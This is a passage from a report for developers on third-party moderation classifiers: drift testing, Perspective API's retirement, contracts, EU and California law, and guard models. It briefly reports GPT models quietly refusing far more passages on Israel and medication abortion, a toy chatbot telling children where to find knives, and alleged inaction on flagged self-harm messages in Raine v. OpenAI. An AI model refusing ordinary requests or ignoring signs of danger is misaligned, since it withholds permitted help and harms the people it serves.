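This takes little time or money. OpenAI allows free-tier users 5,000 moderation requests a day and 10,000 tokens a minute, so 1,000 messages of about 250 tokens each would take around 25 minutes. Running 1,000 messages of up to 1,000 characters each through AWS's content filters would cost 15 cents a day.

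*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public version of this check. The system sends 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. The researchers chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so that a flag or refusal would probably be caused by the topic and not by insults or swearing. The system runs the test biweekly.

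In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues note political events around the same time but don't claim to know the causes. Both changes were in the chat models' own refusals, so a developer who monitored only the moderation endpoint would have missed them. Developers whose applications depend on a language model should also run their test set through that model.

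### Testing whether the filter became stricter

Suppose a developer runs the daily check on 1,000 messages and finds that 40 decisions have changed since the first day:

| | Flagged today | Passed today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged on the first day | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Passed on the first day | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

If repeated scoring normally gives the same decisions, 40 changes are enough to show that something is different. The developer also wants to know whether the filter has become stricter overall or whether the changes are a random mixture. McNemar's test answers this using only the messages whose decisions changed:

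statistic = (newly flagged − newly passed)² ÷ (newly flagged + newly passed) = (30 − 10)² ÷ 40 = 10.

If each changed message had been equally likely to move in either direction, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. So the filter has almost certainly become stricter on messages like these.

The test is sensitive because it compares each message's result today with its result on the first day. A developer who kept only the totals would see 100 flags on the first day and 120 today. Two separate samples of 1,000 messages would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time by chance, so the developer might conclude that the classifier had not changed.

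McNemar's test can also miss a large change. If the filter started flagging 200 messages it used to allow and stopped flagging 200 others, the statistic would be zero, even though the filter had reversed 40% of its decisions. The developer should therefore look at the number of changed decisions as well as the statistic.

If the test is run every day with a cut-off of 3.84, random variation could cause around 18 false alarms a year. A cut-off of 10.83 would reduce that to about one every three years, but it would narrowly miss the example, which has a statistic of 10. The easiest solution is to treat anything above 3.84 as a reason to score the set again an hour later. A real update will produce much the same changes the second time, while random variation will tend to affect different messages.

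### Deciding what to do about an update

A stricter filter may be better or worse for the application. The labels on the test set make it possible to tell. Suppose the 40 changed messages break down like this:

| | Acceptable | Violating |
|---|---|---|
| Newly flagged | 24 | 6 |
| Newly passed | 8 | 2 |

The update added 16 wrong blocks (24 − 8) and removed 4 misses (6 − 2). If both applications got these results, the update would help the homework helper and harm the crime-fiction tool. For the homework helper, a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, so the total harm from errors would fall by 20 (16 × 1 − 4 × 9). For the crime-fiction tool, a wrong block is four times as bad as a miss, so the total would rise by 60 (16 × 4 − 4 × 1). Because the test set contains extra borderline messages, a developer should weight the results to match real traffic before relying on the exact figures.

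The homework helper's developer can accept the update and record the new scores as the baseline. The crime-fiction developer should go back to the old snapshot if there is one. Otherwise, the developer can use fresh data to choose a new threshold. Until that threshold is ready, the developer can send the newly flagged kinds of message to a reviewer instead of blocking them.

### Keeping up with new language

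A fixed test set can reveal changes in the classifier but not changes in what users write. In the example of the coded insult, every message in the set predates the insult, so the daily check would show no change while the filter missed more and more abuse.

The developer therefore needs to label a second sample, drawn from recent traffic, perhaps once a month. It should include plenty of low-scoring messages, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a new insult will probably give it a low score. User reports take little effort to collect and often identify messages that the filter missed. They can't replace the sample, though, because users can't report abuse they don't see and rarely report it once they stop expecting anyone to act.

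When the monthly sample shows that the classifier is missing a new term, the developer can add the term to the application's own short list, with human review for innocent uses, and report the gap to the provider. Lowering the threshold is usually a poor response. If messages containing a new insult score 0.05, for example, a threshold low enough to catch them would also block a large share of ordinary conversation.

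## Retirement of a service and the cost of switching

Pinning a snapshot protects an application from updates only while the provider keeps the service running. When a provider shuts down a classifier, every developer who uses it has to find a replacement by the provider's deadline.

### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 and never charged for it. By February 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Jigsaw's later *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion a day, from more than 1,000 partners.

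Some of those partners built their moderation around the scores. The New York Times used them to decide which comments its moderators should read first and to approve the ones most likely to pass. It tripled the number of articles open to comments. The gaming platform FACEIT used the scores to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. Cofina, a Portuguese media company, said it had reduced its human moderation by 60%.

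The service ends after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a shift in its own mission to new challenges. It offers no direct migration support. It stopped considering requests for larger quotas after February 2026, so developers who want to score an archive before the closure have to do so within their existing quota.

Some site operators may not notice when Perspective stops responding. Coral is Vox Media's commenting software for news sites. One of its older plugins, described in Coral's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, skips its toxicity check by default if Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds. If the plugin treats a closed service like a slow one, any site still running it in January will publish comments without that check.

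### Researchers who relied on it

In their 2026 paper on the closure, Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective against other classifiers or human labels | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

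The true number is probably higher, since the researchers couldn't obtain the full text of 57 candidate papers, and following citations turned up 12 papers that their searches had missed.

The paper gives several reasons for this dependence on Perspective. Perspective appeared in 2017, when online abuse was a growing political concern and Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The service was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and returned a single number that was easy to use. Google's name made it credible, and Jigsaw published more documentation than most competitors. Once well-known benchmarks used Perspective, later researchers had to use it to get comparable results. That last reason is plausible, but the paper supports it with qualitative evidence and doesn't measure how much it influenced researchers' choices.

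Using one classifier for several purposes can also hide its mistakes. Suppose researchers remove everything Perspective classifies as toxic from a language model's training data, including harmless posts by gay users that it misclassified. If they then use Perspective to score the model's replies, the model will look less toxic, but the score won't show that harmless posts were removed.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released scores for 5.9 million texts. The release contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some posts may no longer be available. Perspective's scores don't come with a model version, so the researchers recorded the time of each request.

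Researchers can compare future classifiers against these fixed scores, but can't use them to reproduce a study from 2020, because Jigsaw had retrained the model since then. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. As an example of such a handover, they cite Dynabench, a testing platform that moved from Meta to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

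### How much notice OpenAI gives

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers on April 28, 2025 that it would retire its older moderation classifier, and it shut the classifier down on October 27. The names text-moderation-007, text-moderation-stable and text-moderation-latest all stopped working that day. OpenAI's *text-moderation-stable* shows that "stable" was an alias for the 007 snapshot, so developers who had chosen it to avoid surprises also lost access.

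The replacement, omni-moderation, had been available since September 2024, and a simple application could switch by changing the model name. But the new classifier had two extra categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", either of which could trigger the overall flag. A crime-fiction tool that blocked every flagged message might have started blocking questions about shoplifting after switching. OpenAI had also recalibrated the scores, so applications with their own thresholds had to choose them again.

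OpenAI now promises these minimum notice periods:

| Type of model | Notice |
|---|---|
| Generally available models | At least 6 months |
| Specialised variants and image-generation models | At least 3 months |
| Preview models | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |

OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it. In that case it promises only "as much notice as reasonably possible", with no minimum.

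The notice can be shorter than six months even without a stated emergency. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o chat models on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice for models that had been generally available for about two years. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice in its retirement list.

OpenAI built omni-moderation on GPT-4o, but the classifier wasn't on the November 2026 retirement list. It is a separate model, so OpenAI can keep running it after retiring GPT-4o. Still, developers would be wise to prepare for a successor. The notice policy doesn't specify whether a moderation classifier counts as a generally available model or a specialised variant. If OpenAI announced a retirement in early December 2026, the normal minimum notice would allow it to shut down the classifier in June 2027 if it is a generally available model, or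 in March if it is a specialised variant. OpenAI's list of models includes a shutdown date for those it plans to retire, and a developer can check that field in the daily test of the classifier's scores.

### What ties an application to a classifier

The call to a moderation API is easy to replace. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a library that puts OpenAI's classifier behind a common interface for guardrails. An application that uses this interface can change classifiers without changing the code around the call.

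The developer's rules are harder to transfer to a new classifier. Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes an early version of the software that used a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scored higher was warned and could rewrite it. If the rewritten comment also scored above 0.8, Coral held it for a moderator. Both steps depend on Perspective's scores, so a new classifier could change how many people see the warning and how many comments wait for review.

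Moderators also get used to a particular classifier. Coral showed them each comment's toxicity score, and someone who has read thousands of comments marked 85% will have a good idea of which ones need attention. With a different classifier, 85% may mean something else, and moderators may trust the scores too much or too little until they learn the new scale.

Old logs also lose some of their value. If a forum's average toxicity score falls in the month it changes classifiers, the drop isn't evidence that its members have become more polite. A forum that bans people after several high scores has a more immediate problem, because it will be combining scores from two different scales.

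Users may appeal a decision after the classifier behind it has been retired. Suppose FACEIT bans a player in December 2026 and the player appeals in January. A moderator can reread the messages but can no longer rescore them with Perspective. To explain the original decision, FACEIT needs to have saved the messages, the scores, the threshold and the rule it applied. Developers should save these records for every block or ban while the old service is still running, subject to their privacy obligations.

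Developers who rely on the moderation scores that OpenAI attaches to its models' replies will lose them if they switch to another company's language model. They can still call OpenAI's moderation endpoint separately, but they have to write the code for it and decide what the application does when the call fails. A developer who leaves an OpenAI model on Azure also loses the default filter, and has to replace it at the same time as the model.

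### Converting Perspective's attributes

Suppose a forum wants to replace Perspective with OpenAI's endpoint. Perspective API offers seven main attributes, as it calls its categories. The closest equivalents are:

| Perspective | OpenAI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | harassment | A rude comment aimed at nobody may pass |
| Severe toxicity | None | OpenAI's scores measure confidence, not severity |
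| Insult | harassment | Separate rules for toxicity and insults become one |
| Profanity | None | Swearing alone breaks no OpenAI category |
| Identity attack | hate | OpenAI covers a fixed list of characteristics, without age |
| Threat | harassment/threatening and hate/threatening | The rule has to check both |
| Sexually explicit | sexual | OpenAI excludes sex education |

A forum that bans swearing will need a word list. Some experimental attributes mentioned in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* are also difficult to replace. OpenAI has no category for spam, and its harassment category covers "any target", whereas Perspective had an attribute for attacks on other commenters. A political forum that allows harsh remarks about ministers but not about its own members can't use OpenAI's scores to separate the two kinds of remark.

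OpenAI's classifier also covers categories that Perspective's main attributes don't, including self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the forum blocks every post that gets the overall flag, it may start blocking posts from members who write about cutting themselves. The developer should therefore start by blocking only on the categories that match the old rules, then decide separately what to do about the others.

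### Why 0.8 doesn't carry over

According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. OpenAI's score is meant to be the probability that a comment violates OpenAI's policy. The two scores would measure different things even if both classifiers were perfectly calibrated.

Perhaps eight readers in ten would call the comment "This article is complete shit" rude, so Perspective should score it about 0.8. It doesn't harass anyone, so OpenAI's harassment score should be close to 0. "Nobody here wants you, so do us all a favour and leave" contains no rude words, and fewer readers might call it toxic, but it clearly targets someone and could get a high harassment score. A threshold on OpenAI's score low enough to catch the first comment would also catch a lot of ordinary criticism.

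In the study of tweets to British election candidates, Perspective's scores didn't match its documentation either. The forum should also remove any adjustments it made for Perspective's faults. For example, a developer who raised the threshold for German because Perspective scored German text too highly has no reason to keep it raised after switching to OpenAI.

### Running both classifiers before the switch

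For language models, OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through the old and new versions before switching. The same method works for classifiers. The old classifier keeps making the decisions while the application also sends each comment to the new one and records its scores.

Suppose a forum receives 50,000 comments in a month, and Perspective scores 600 of them at 0.8 or above. The developer replaces that score with the highest of OpenAI's harassment and hate scores for each comment. A threshold of 0.8 would then flag only 180 comments, but a threshold of 0.45 would flag 600, the number the moderators are used to reading.

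They aren't the same 600. Both classifiers flag 350 comments, and each flags another 250 that the other passes. The forum's staff label those 500 according to its own policy:

| | Acceptable | Violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by Perspective | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Flagged only by OpenAI | 130 | 120 | 250 |

The switch would remove 70 wrong flags (200 − 130) and catch 70 more violations (120 − 50). The staff don't need to label the other 49,500 comments to compare the two classifiers, because the forum would treat those comments the same way after the switch. But they should read the 50 violations that only Perspective caught. A word list will catch them if most are swearing, but if most are threats, the new rule needs a lower threshold for threats.

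The forum can start with a threshold that matches the old workload. Once it has labels, it can choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Testing the new classifier only on published comments is an easy mistake. In a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after Coral warned them about it. The new filter will have to score first drafts, so the test should run both classifiers on those drafts.

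As of December 5, 2026, Perspective users have less than four weeks left to collect its scores for comparison with a replacement. A developer who hasn't chosen a replacement can save comments with their Perspective scores now and run other classifiers on them later.

### Discourse moves its customers

Discourse, which makes forum software, had an official Perspective plugin. The plugin's guide suggested warning users at a score of about 0.85 and sending posts to moderators above 0.9. The plugin could also score old posts and store the results with them.

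After the shutdown notice, Discourse staff contacted customers who used the plugin and directed them to the company's automated workflows. The workflows can use Discourse's Decision models, which a staff member described as "very cheap and included in every hosting tier", so the change may cost nothing extra for a forum that Discourse hosts. Staff had already been recommending another feature, which uses a language model and, unlike Perspective, lets each community set its own rules.

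But the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9 and the stored scores were specific to Perspective, so they aren't useful with a new model. Each forum still has to check whether the replacement makes acceptable decisions. One administrator wrote that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for his community and that Perspective was his only toxicity tool. A staff member suggested a newer version of Gemini Flash, which may well solve his problem, but he will have to test it on his own forum.

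### Are developers really locked in?

There is a good argument that switching to another moderation classifier isn't hard. OpenAI and Mistral AI offer classifiers for free, paid services are cheap, and most cover similar kinds of harm. Competitors also want Perspective's users. For example, Moderation API, which sells a replacement, publishes the old and new code side by side, and the new version is only a few lines long.

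The testing needn't take much work either. If two people each spend 20 seconds on each of the 500 disputed comments in the example, labelling them takes less than six hours of work in total. For a small application that only blocks flagged messages and keeps few records, changing providers might take a couple of days.

Moderation services often have similar category names but can judge the same text differently. OpenAI's and Mistral AI's endpoints gave opposite verdicts on most sentences praising the Ku Klux Klan. In Moderation API's sample code for switching services, the old program reads a toxicity score and the new one reads a yes-or-no flag. A developer who copies the new code replaces their own threshold with the vendor's judgment, so the program will run without errors but block different people.

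Switching is also much harder for some users than for others. A newspaper with trained moderators and years of appeals has more to convert than a new chatbot. A researcher can't extend a ten-year series of Perspective scores with another classifier, because the old and new scores wouldn't be comparable.

Low prices can increase dependence on a service. Hartmann and colleagues argue that because Perspective was free, researchers adopted it widely and had no alternative when its only funder withdrew. They warn that OpenAI's endpoint recreates the same conditions, since it is free, its categories are fixed, and the model behind its alias can change. Their criticism of the alias is a little too strong because OpenAI also offers a dated snapshot, though it can retire the snapshot too.

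OpenAI said in 2024 that its scores would be much more consistent across future moderation models. If that proves true, its customers will find upgrades easier, but a developer who moves to another provider will still have to choose every threshold again. Developers can reduce this work by using the labelled messages they keep for the daily check to test the next classifier, whoever makes it.

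## Who is responsible for the outcome

A developer who switches providers gets a new classifier and contract but is still accountable to the same users. OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms both leave the developer responsible for how the application uses moderation results. Laws in the EU and California also place duties on whoever runs the application, even if another company built its filter.

### What OpenAI's contract leaves to the developer

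Businesses that use OpenAI's API accept its Services Agreement. The May 2025 version defines "output" as whatever the services return in response to the customer's input, which presumably includes moderation scores. The customer is "solely responsible" for how it uses output and for judging whether that output is accurate and appropriate for the customer's purpose. If the classifier wrongly gives a novelist's question a score of 0.95 and a crime-fiction tool blocks it, the tool's developer is responsible for the block under the agreement.

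OpenAI provides the services "as is", but promises they will match its documentation in all material respects. A developer could therefore complain if a documented category disappeared from the results. But OpenAI doesn't promise any error rate in the documentation, so a developer who loses customers to false positives has little basis for a complaint.

The financial risks are also uneven:

- OpenAI's liability is generally limited to what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months. A developer who spends $200 a month on a language model could recover at most $2,400. One who uses only the free moderation endpoint could recover nothing.
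- If a third party brings a claim related to the developer's application, the developer has to defend OpenAI and pay any damages, with no limit.
- OpenAI makes a similar promise to its customers, but only for intellectual property claims.

The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These terms only divide costs between the two companies, so they don't prevent an injured user from suing either of them.

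The current agreement is dated January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists the same 12-month limit in its machine-written summary. In April 2026, OpenAI and the US government's purchasing agency agreed on a version for government customers that drops the customer's duty to defend OpenAI and lifts the limit for deaths and injuries caused by negligence. A startup that accepts the standard agreement gets neither change. Federal law restricts what agencies can promise, which probably explains part of the difference.

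A developer who replaces a provider's filter can also lose some legal protection. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), API customers lose their protection against copyright claims if they disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant filtering or safety feature. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* similarly lists filters that customers must keep on for particular uses.

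### Permitted uses of the moderation endpoint

In 2022, OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* stated that the moderation endpoint supported only content from OpenAI's own API, not third-party traffic. That would have ruled out using it on forum posts written by people. The current guide has no such restriction. OpenAI now suggests using the results to filter content, send it for review or intervene with accounts that submit flagged content.

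OpenAI's guide also tells developers not to treat the scores as an automatic blocking decision, and its service terms require developers to follow the documentation. A developer who blocks every flagged message probably isn't breaking those terms, because the same guide recommends using the flag for a "first-pass decision". But if a wrongly blocked user complained, OpenAI could point out that it had advised against relying on the score alone. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends human review wherever possible and a way for users to report problems to a person.

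OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as education, medicine and employment without human review. Locking a pupil out of a course because of a self-harm flag might count as a high-stakes action, though hiding one message in a homework helper is unlikely to.

The policies also restrict the use of OpenAI's labels and scores to train substitutes for its models or services, unless the customer's agreement allows it. The May 2025 agreement allowed customers to train classifiers on OpenAI's output if they didn't distribute or sell the classifiers. Under those terms, a forum could train its own filter on OpenAI's flags but couldn't sell it to other forums.

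### Microsoft's rules and advice

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct requires customers to put strong controls on what enters and leaves their applications, test them continuously and give users a way to report problems. It also bans certain content, including graphic violence and gore, "regardless of content filter settings". A writing tool for novelists that blocks only high-severity content could therefore break Microsoft's rules with a scene that its filter allowed.

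Customers can send harmful messages to Microsoft's Content Safety service for checking, but they can't use the service to build a collection of harmful content unless it is for testing and improving their own safety systems. A developer can therefore probably keep blocked messages as a test set.

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the service gives no general accuracy figure because accuracy depends on the customer's data and use. It advises customers to measure their own false positive and false negative rates, starting with perhaps 50 examples per category. If the classifier misses 5 of 50 violations, the best estimate of the false negative rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem but is too small to produce a reliable figure for publication.

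### Suspension and the talking bear

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI can suspend a customer to comply with the law, to prevent a security emergency (which includes a credible risk of harm), or for breaking the agreement or OpenAI's policies. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, but it can act without notice when necessary. Customers can appeal policy enforcement. Microsoft can remove access at its sole discretion.

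A suspension could disable both an application's language model and its moderation filter. OpenAI recommends attaching a scrambled user identifier to every request, partly so that one person's misuse is less likely to interrupt service for everyone else.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of a talking teddy bear called Kumma, in November 2025, saying the developer had violated its policies. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Testers from the US consumer group PIRG had found that it told them where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy stopped selling the bear during a safety review, then put it back on sale later that month.

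The public statements don't establish whether FoloToy used OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The endpoint might have caught some of the sexual content, but none of its thirteen categories covers telling a small child where the knives are. FoloToy knew children would use the bear and could have run the tests that an outside group later ran before selling it. OpenAI could enforce its rules by cutting off access, but did so only after that group published its findings.

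### Duties under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, regulates services that carry or store other people's content. A forum with users in the EU must comply with the Act even if the forum's owner is outside the EU and another company runs its classifier.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Describe moderation tools in the terms of service, including automated decisions and human review | All intermediary services |
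| Give users reasons when restricting their content, including any use of automation | Hosting services of any size |
| Report each year on automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate | Intermediary services, except small companies |
| Handle complaints under qualified staff, and not by automation alone | Online platforms, except small companies |

"Small companies" here means those with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. They lose these exemptions if the EU designates their service as a very large platform.

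The crime-fiction tool doesn't publish users' messages, so it isn't an online platform under the law. It is less clear whether refusing a private prompt could count as restricting hosted content.

### Explaining a removal

Suppose someone on a local politics forum writes, "Get this clown off the council before he wrecks another school." OpenAI's endpoint gives the comment a harassment score of 0.83, and the forum removes it. The law requires the forum to tell the user which facts it relied on, which rule the comment broke and why. The score doesn't show which words were at fault, and "harassment" is OpenAI's category rather than one of the forum's rules.

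| The notice needs | What the endpoint provides | What the forum has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The facts behind the decision | A category and a score | The words that caused the problem |
| The rule and why it applies | OpenAI's category name | Its own rule and an explanation |
| Any use of automation | Evidence that a classifier flagged the comment | Whether a person made the decision |
| Ways to challenge it | Nothing | Its complaint process and other remedies |

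A moderator who reads the comment might restore it after deciding that the forum allows rude remarks about councillors. If the forum instead asks a language model to explain the classifier's score, the explanation may sound convincing without describing what caused the score. That cause is even harder to identify because OpenAI has not published its labelling instructions.

An application that shows users the classifier's category name can give them the wrong reason for a moderation decision. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* uses "you are an idiot" as an example of text that its classifier correctly flags as hate, but the note defines hate as an attack based on characteristics such as race or religion. A forum that copied "hate" into its notice would be accusing the user of something much worse than an insult.

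### Reporting an error rate

The precision-recall figures that OpenAI publishes aren't error rates, so the forum has to measure its own mistakes. The Digital Services Act doesn't prescribe a formula for measuring them.

Suppose a forum's filter removes 10,000 posts in a year. Users complain about 200 of the removals, and staff reverse 80. Staff also check a random sample of 400 removals and find that 60 were wrong, which suggests that the filter wrongly removed about 1,500 of the year's million acceptable posts.

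| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Complaints that succeeded | 40% |
| Removals reversed after a complaint | 0.8% |
| Removals that were wrong, estimated from the sample | 15% |
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed | About 0.15% |

All four figures are correct, and a forum that wanted to look good could choose a very small one. The 15% figure is the most useful to someone whose post has been removed. None of the four figures measures missed violations. Measuring those would require staff to check posts that the filter allowed.

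### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, places duties on a chatbot's operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. The law covers chatbots that can meet users' social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations, with exceptions for customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

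As signed in October 2025, the law requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish its details. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state on their referrals and protocols, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

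A moderation classifier can help detect messages about suicide, but it doesn't refer the user to crisis support. On Azure, the default filter may respond to such a message with an error. If the application then displays "Something went wrong", its operator has blocked the message and left a person in danger without help. The application has to recognise the self-harm category in the error and show the crisis information itself.

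OpenAI's self-harm score also probably would not count as an evidence-based measure of suicidal ideation. In the test by Krishnan and colleagues, it identified the severity of posts poorly.

### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Detecting danger doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about killing himself. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. It also alleges that a photograph he sent on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk.

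These are allegations, and OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, attributing the death to misuse of ChatGPT. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms, which prohibit bypassing safeguards and prohibit use by anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

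The case concerns OpenAI's own product, so it can't settle how to divide responsibility between a provider and an outside developer. But the complaint describes two separate failures that could occur in any application. A better classifier might have given the photograph a higher score. It wouldn't have helped with the 23 messages that had allegedly already received very high scores, where the alleged failure was in how OpenAI responded. A developer who uses a provider's classifier is responsible for deciding how to respond to its scores.

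### Should providers bear more of the responsibility?

A common principle in law and economics, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For faults in the classifier itself, that is usually the provider, because only the provider can retrain the model or correct its labels. If it doesn't, thousands of developers have to find the same fault separately, and many never will.

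Another reason to hold the provider liable too is that an injured user would be more likely to receive compensation. A small developer may have promised to cover OpenAI's legal costs without having enough money to compensate even one user. Liability would also give providers a stronger reason to reveal weaknesses such as Perspective's 501-character limit.

Making providers more liable could hurt developers and their users. Providers might make their classifiers stricter, because they could be sued far more easily over missed violations than over blocked jokes or novels. They might also start charging for the service or withdraw it, since unlimited liability is a large risk to accept for something they offer for free.

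Developers are better able than the provider to prevent harm that depends on how the application is used, because they know whether their users are more likely to be patients or novelists. They can also delay the launch if the filter isn't good enough. A developer who could blame the provider for every mistake would have less reason to test the filter.

These arguments support dividing responsibility by the cause of the failure. Providers should answer for undisclosed faults, unannounced changes and misleading documentation. Developers should answer for using a classifier on an audience they never tested it for, choosing a bad threshold or ignoring an alarming score. Microsoft already describes reducing AI risks as a responsibility it shares with customers, but a fair division would require providers to accept more financial liability than OpenAI does in its standard contract.

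Sometimes the provider and the developer could each have prevented the harm. If a provider knows that its classifier misses threats in German but doesn't say so, and a developer launches a German forum without testing the classifier, both have failed. A person threatened on that forum shouldn't have to work out each company's exact share of the responsibility before getting compensation. A court could hold both companies liable and leave them to divide the cost.

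Providers can also help without taking over the developer's decisions. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released written safety policies for use with a downloadable moderation model. A developer can read these policies before deciding whether they suit the application, unlike the hidden labelling instructions behind the moderation endpoint. The developer still has to test how the model applies them.

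## Alternatives to relying on one provider's classifier

Developers are responsible for their filter's mistakes, so many will want more control over the filter. They have four main options: adding a custom category to a hosted classifier, running a downloaded guard model, having a language model apply written rules, and training a classifier on their own application's messages.

| Option | What the developer controls | Labelled data | Computing | Added delay |
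|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom category on a hosted service | The definition of the extra category | A few examples and a test set | None | One network request |
| Downloaded guard model | Version, threshold and retirement date | A test set | A graphics processor (GPU) | About 0.2 seconds |
| Model that applies a written policy | The rules, and the version if self-hosted | A test set | A GPU or a hosted service | Often over 0.5 seconds |
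| Classifier trained in-house | Categories, labels, version and threshold | Thousands of examples or more | A GPU for training, often less afterwards | Depends on the model's size |

### Custom categories

AWS lets developers add forbidden topics to a guardrail by writing a short definition and a few sample phrases. A custom topic could stop a budgeting chatbot from telling people to put all their savings into one company's shares, advice that none of OpenAI's categories covers. AWS checks a guardrail's policies in parallel, so the extra topic shouldn't add much delay.

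The developer defines the category to block, but the provider's model applies that definition, so there is still a risk that the provider will update the model or shut it down. Accuracy also varies with the topic, so a published figure for someone else's category wouldn't be much help. The developer has to test the definition on labelled messages to find out whether it also blocks harmless questions, such as "What is a share?"

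### Downloaded guard models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A developer who runs an open-weight guard model decides when to update it, and no provider can switch it off. Messages also stay on the developer's own server, which is useful for an application that handles medical records.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guardrails, tested 33 guardrails and general-purpose models from 17 developers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a guardrail with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and took 0.72 seconds. Real traffic would be harder because the researchers left out borderline prompts. They also used only 300 harmless prompts, so Qwen3Guard's actual false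 positive rate could be as high as about 1%.

Choi and colleagues, who built ExpGuard, compared guard models with hosted services on public test sets. These are F1 scores for prompts, as percentages:

| Classifier | Average of six test sets | OpenAI's own test set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36.7 | 79.0 |
| Azure | 48.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 72.0 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 77.3 |

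The guard models are much more accurate on average, but not on the test set labelled under OpenAI's policy, so a developer whose rules resemble OpenAI's may gain little accuracy by switching to them.

Running a guard model can also be expensive for a small application, even when the price per prompt is low. Qwen3Guard cost $0.129 per 1,000 prompts when it processed them one at a time, which implies a GPU price of about $2.40 an hour. Processing many prompts together cut the cost to $0.004 per 1,000. A busy platform can therefore run the model very cheaply, but a small application that kept such a GPU on all month would pay about $1,750, however few messages it received, whereas OpenAI's endpoint is free.

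A guard model's built-in categories may suit an application no better than a provider's, and they are hard to change. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* Its F1 score was 14% with its own categories and 24% with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it is based on, scored 44% with Bluesky's policy. Specialised training seems to have made Llama Guard worse at applying other policies.

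Guard models have biases too. Stranisci and colleagues measured flag rates on web sentences that at least one simpler filter had flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, respectively.

### Models that apply a written policy

Unlike a classifier trained on labelled examples, a policy-reading model receives the developer's written rules along with each message, so the developer can change the rules by editing a document. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They work as follows:

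1. The developer writes a policy that defines violations and exceptions.
2. The application sends the policy and a message to the model.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict.
4. The developer reads the reasoning behind any mistakes and revises the policy.

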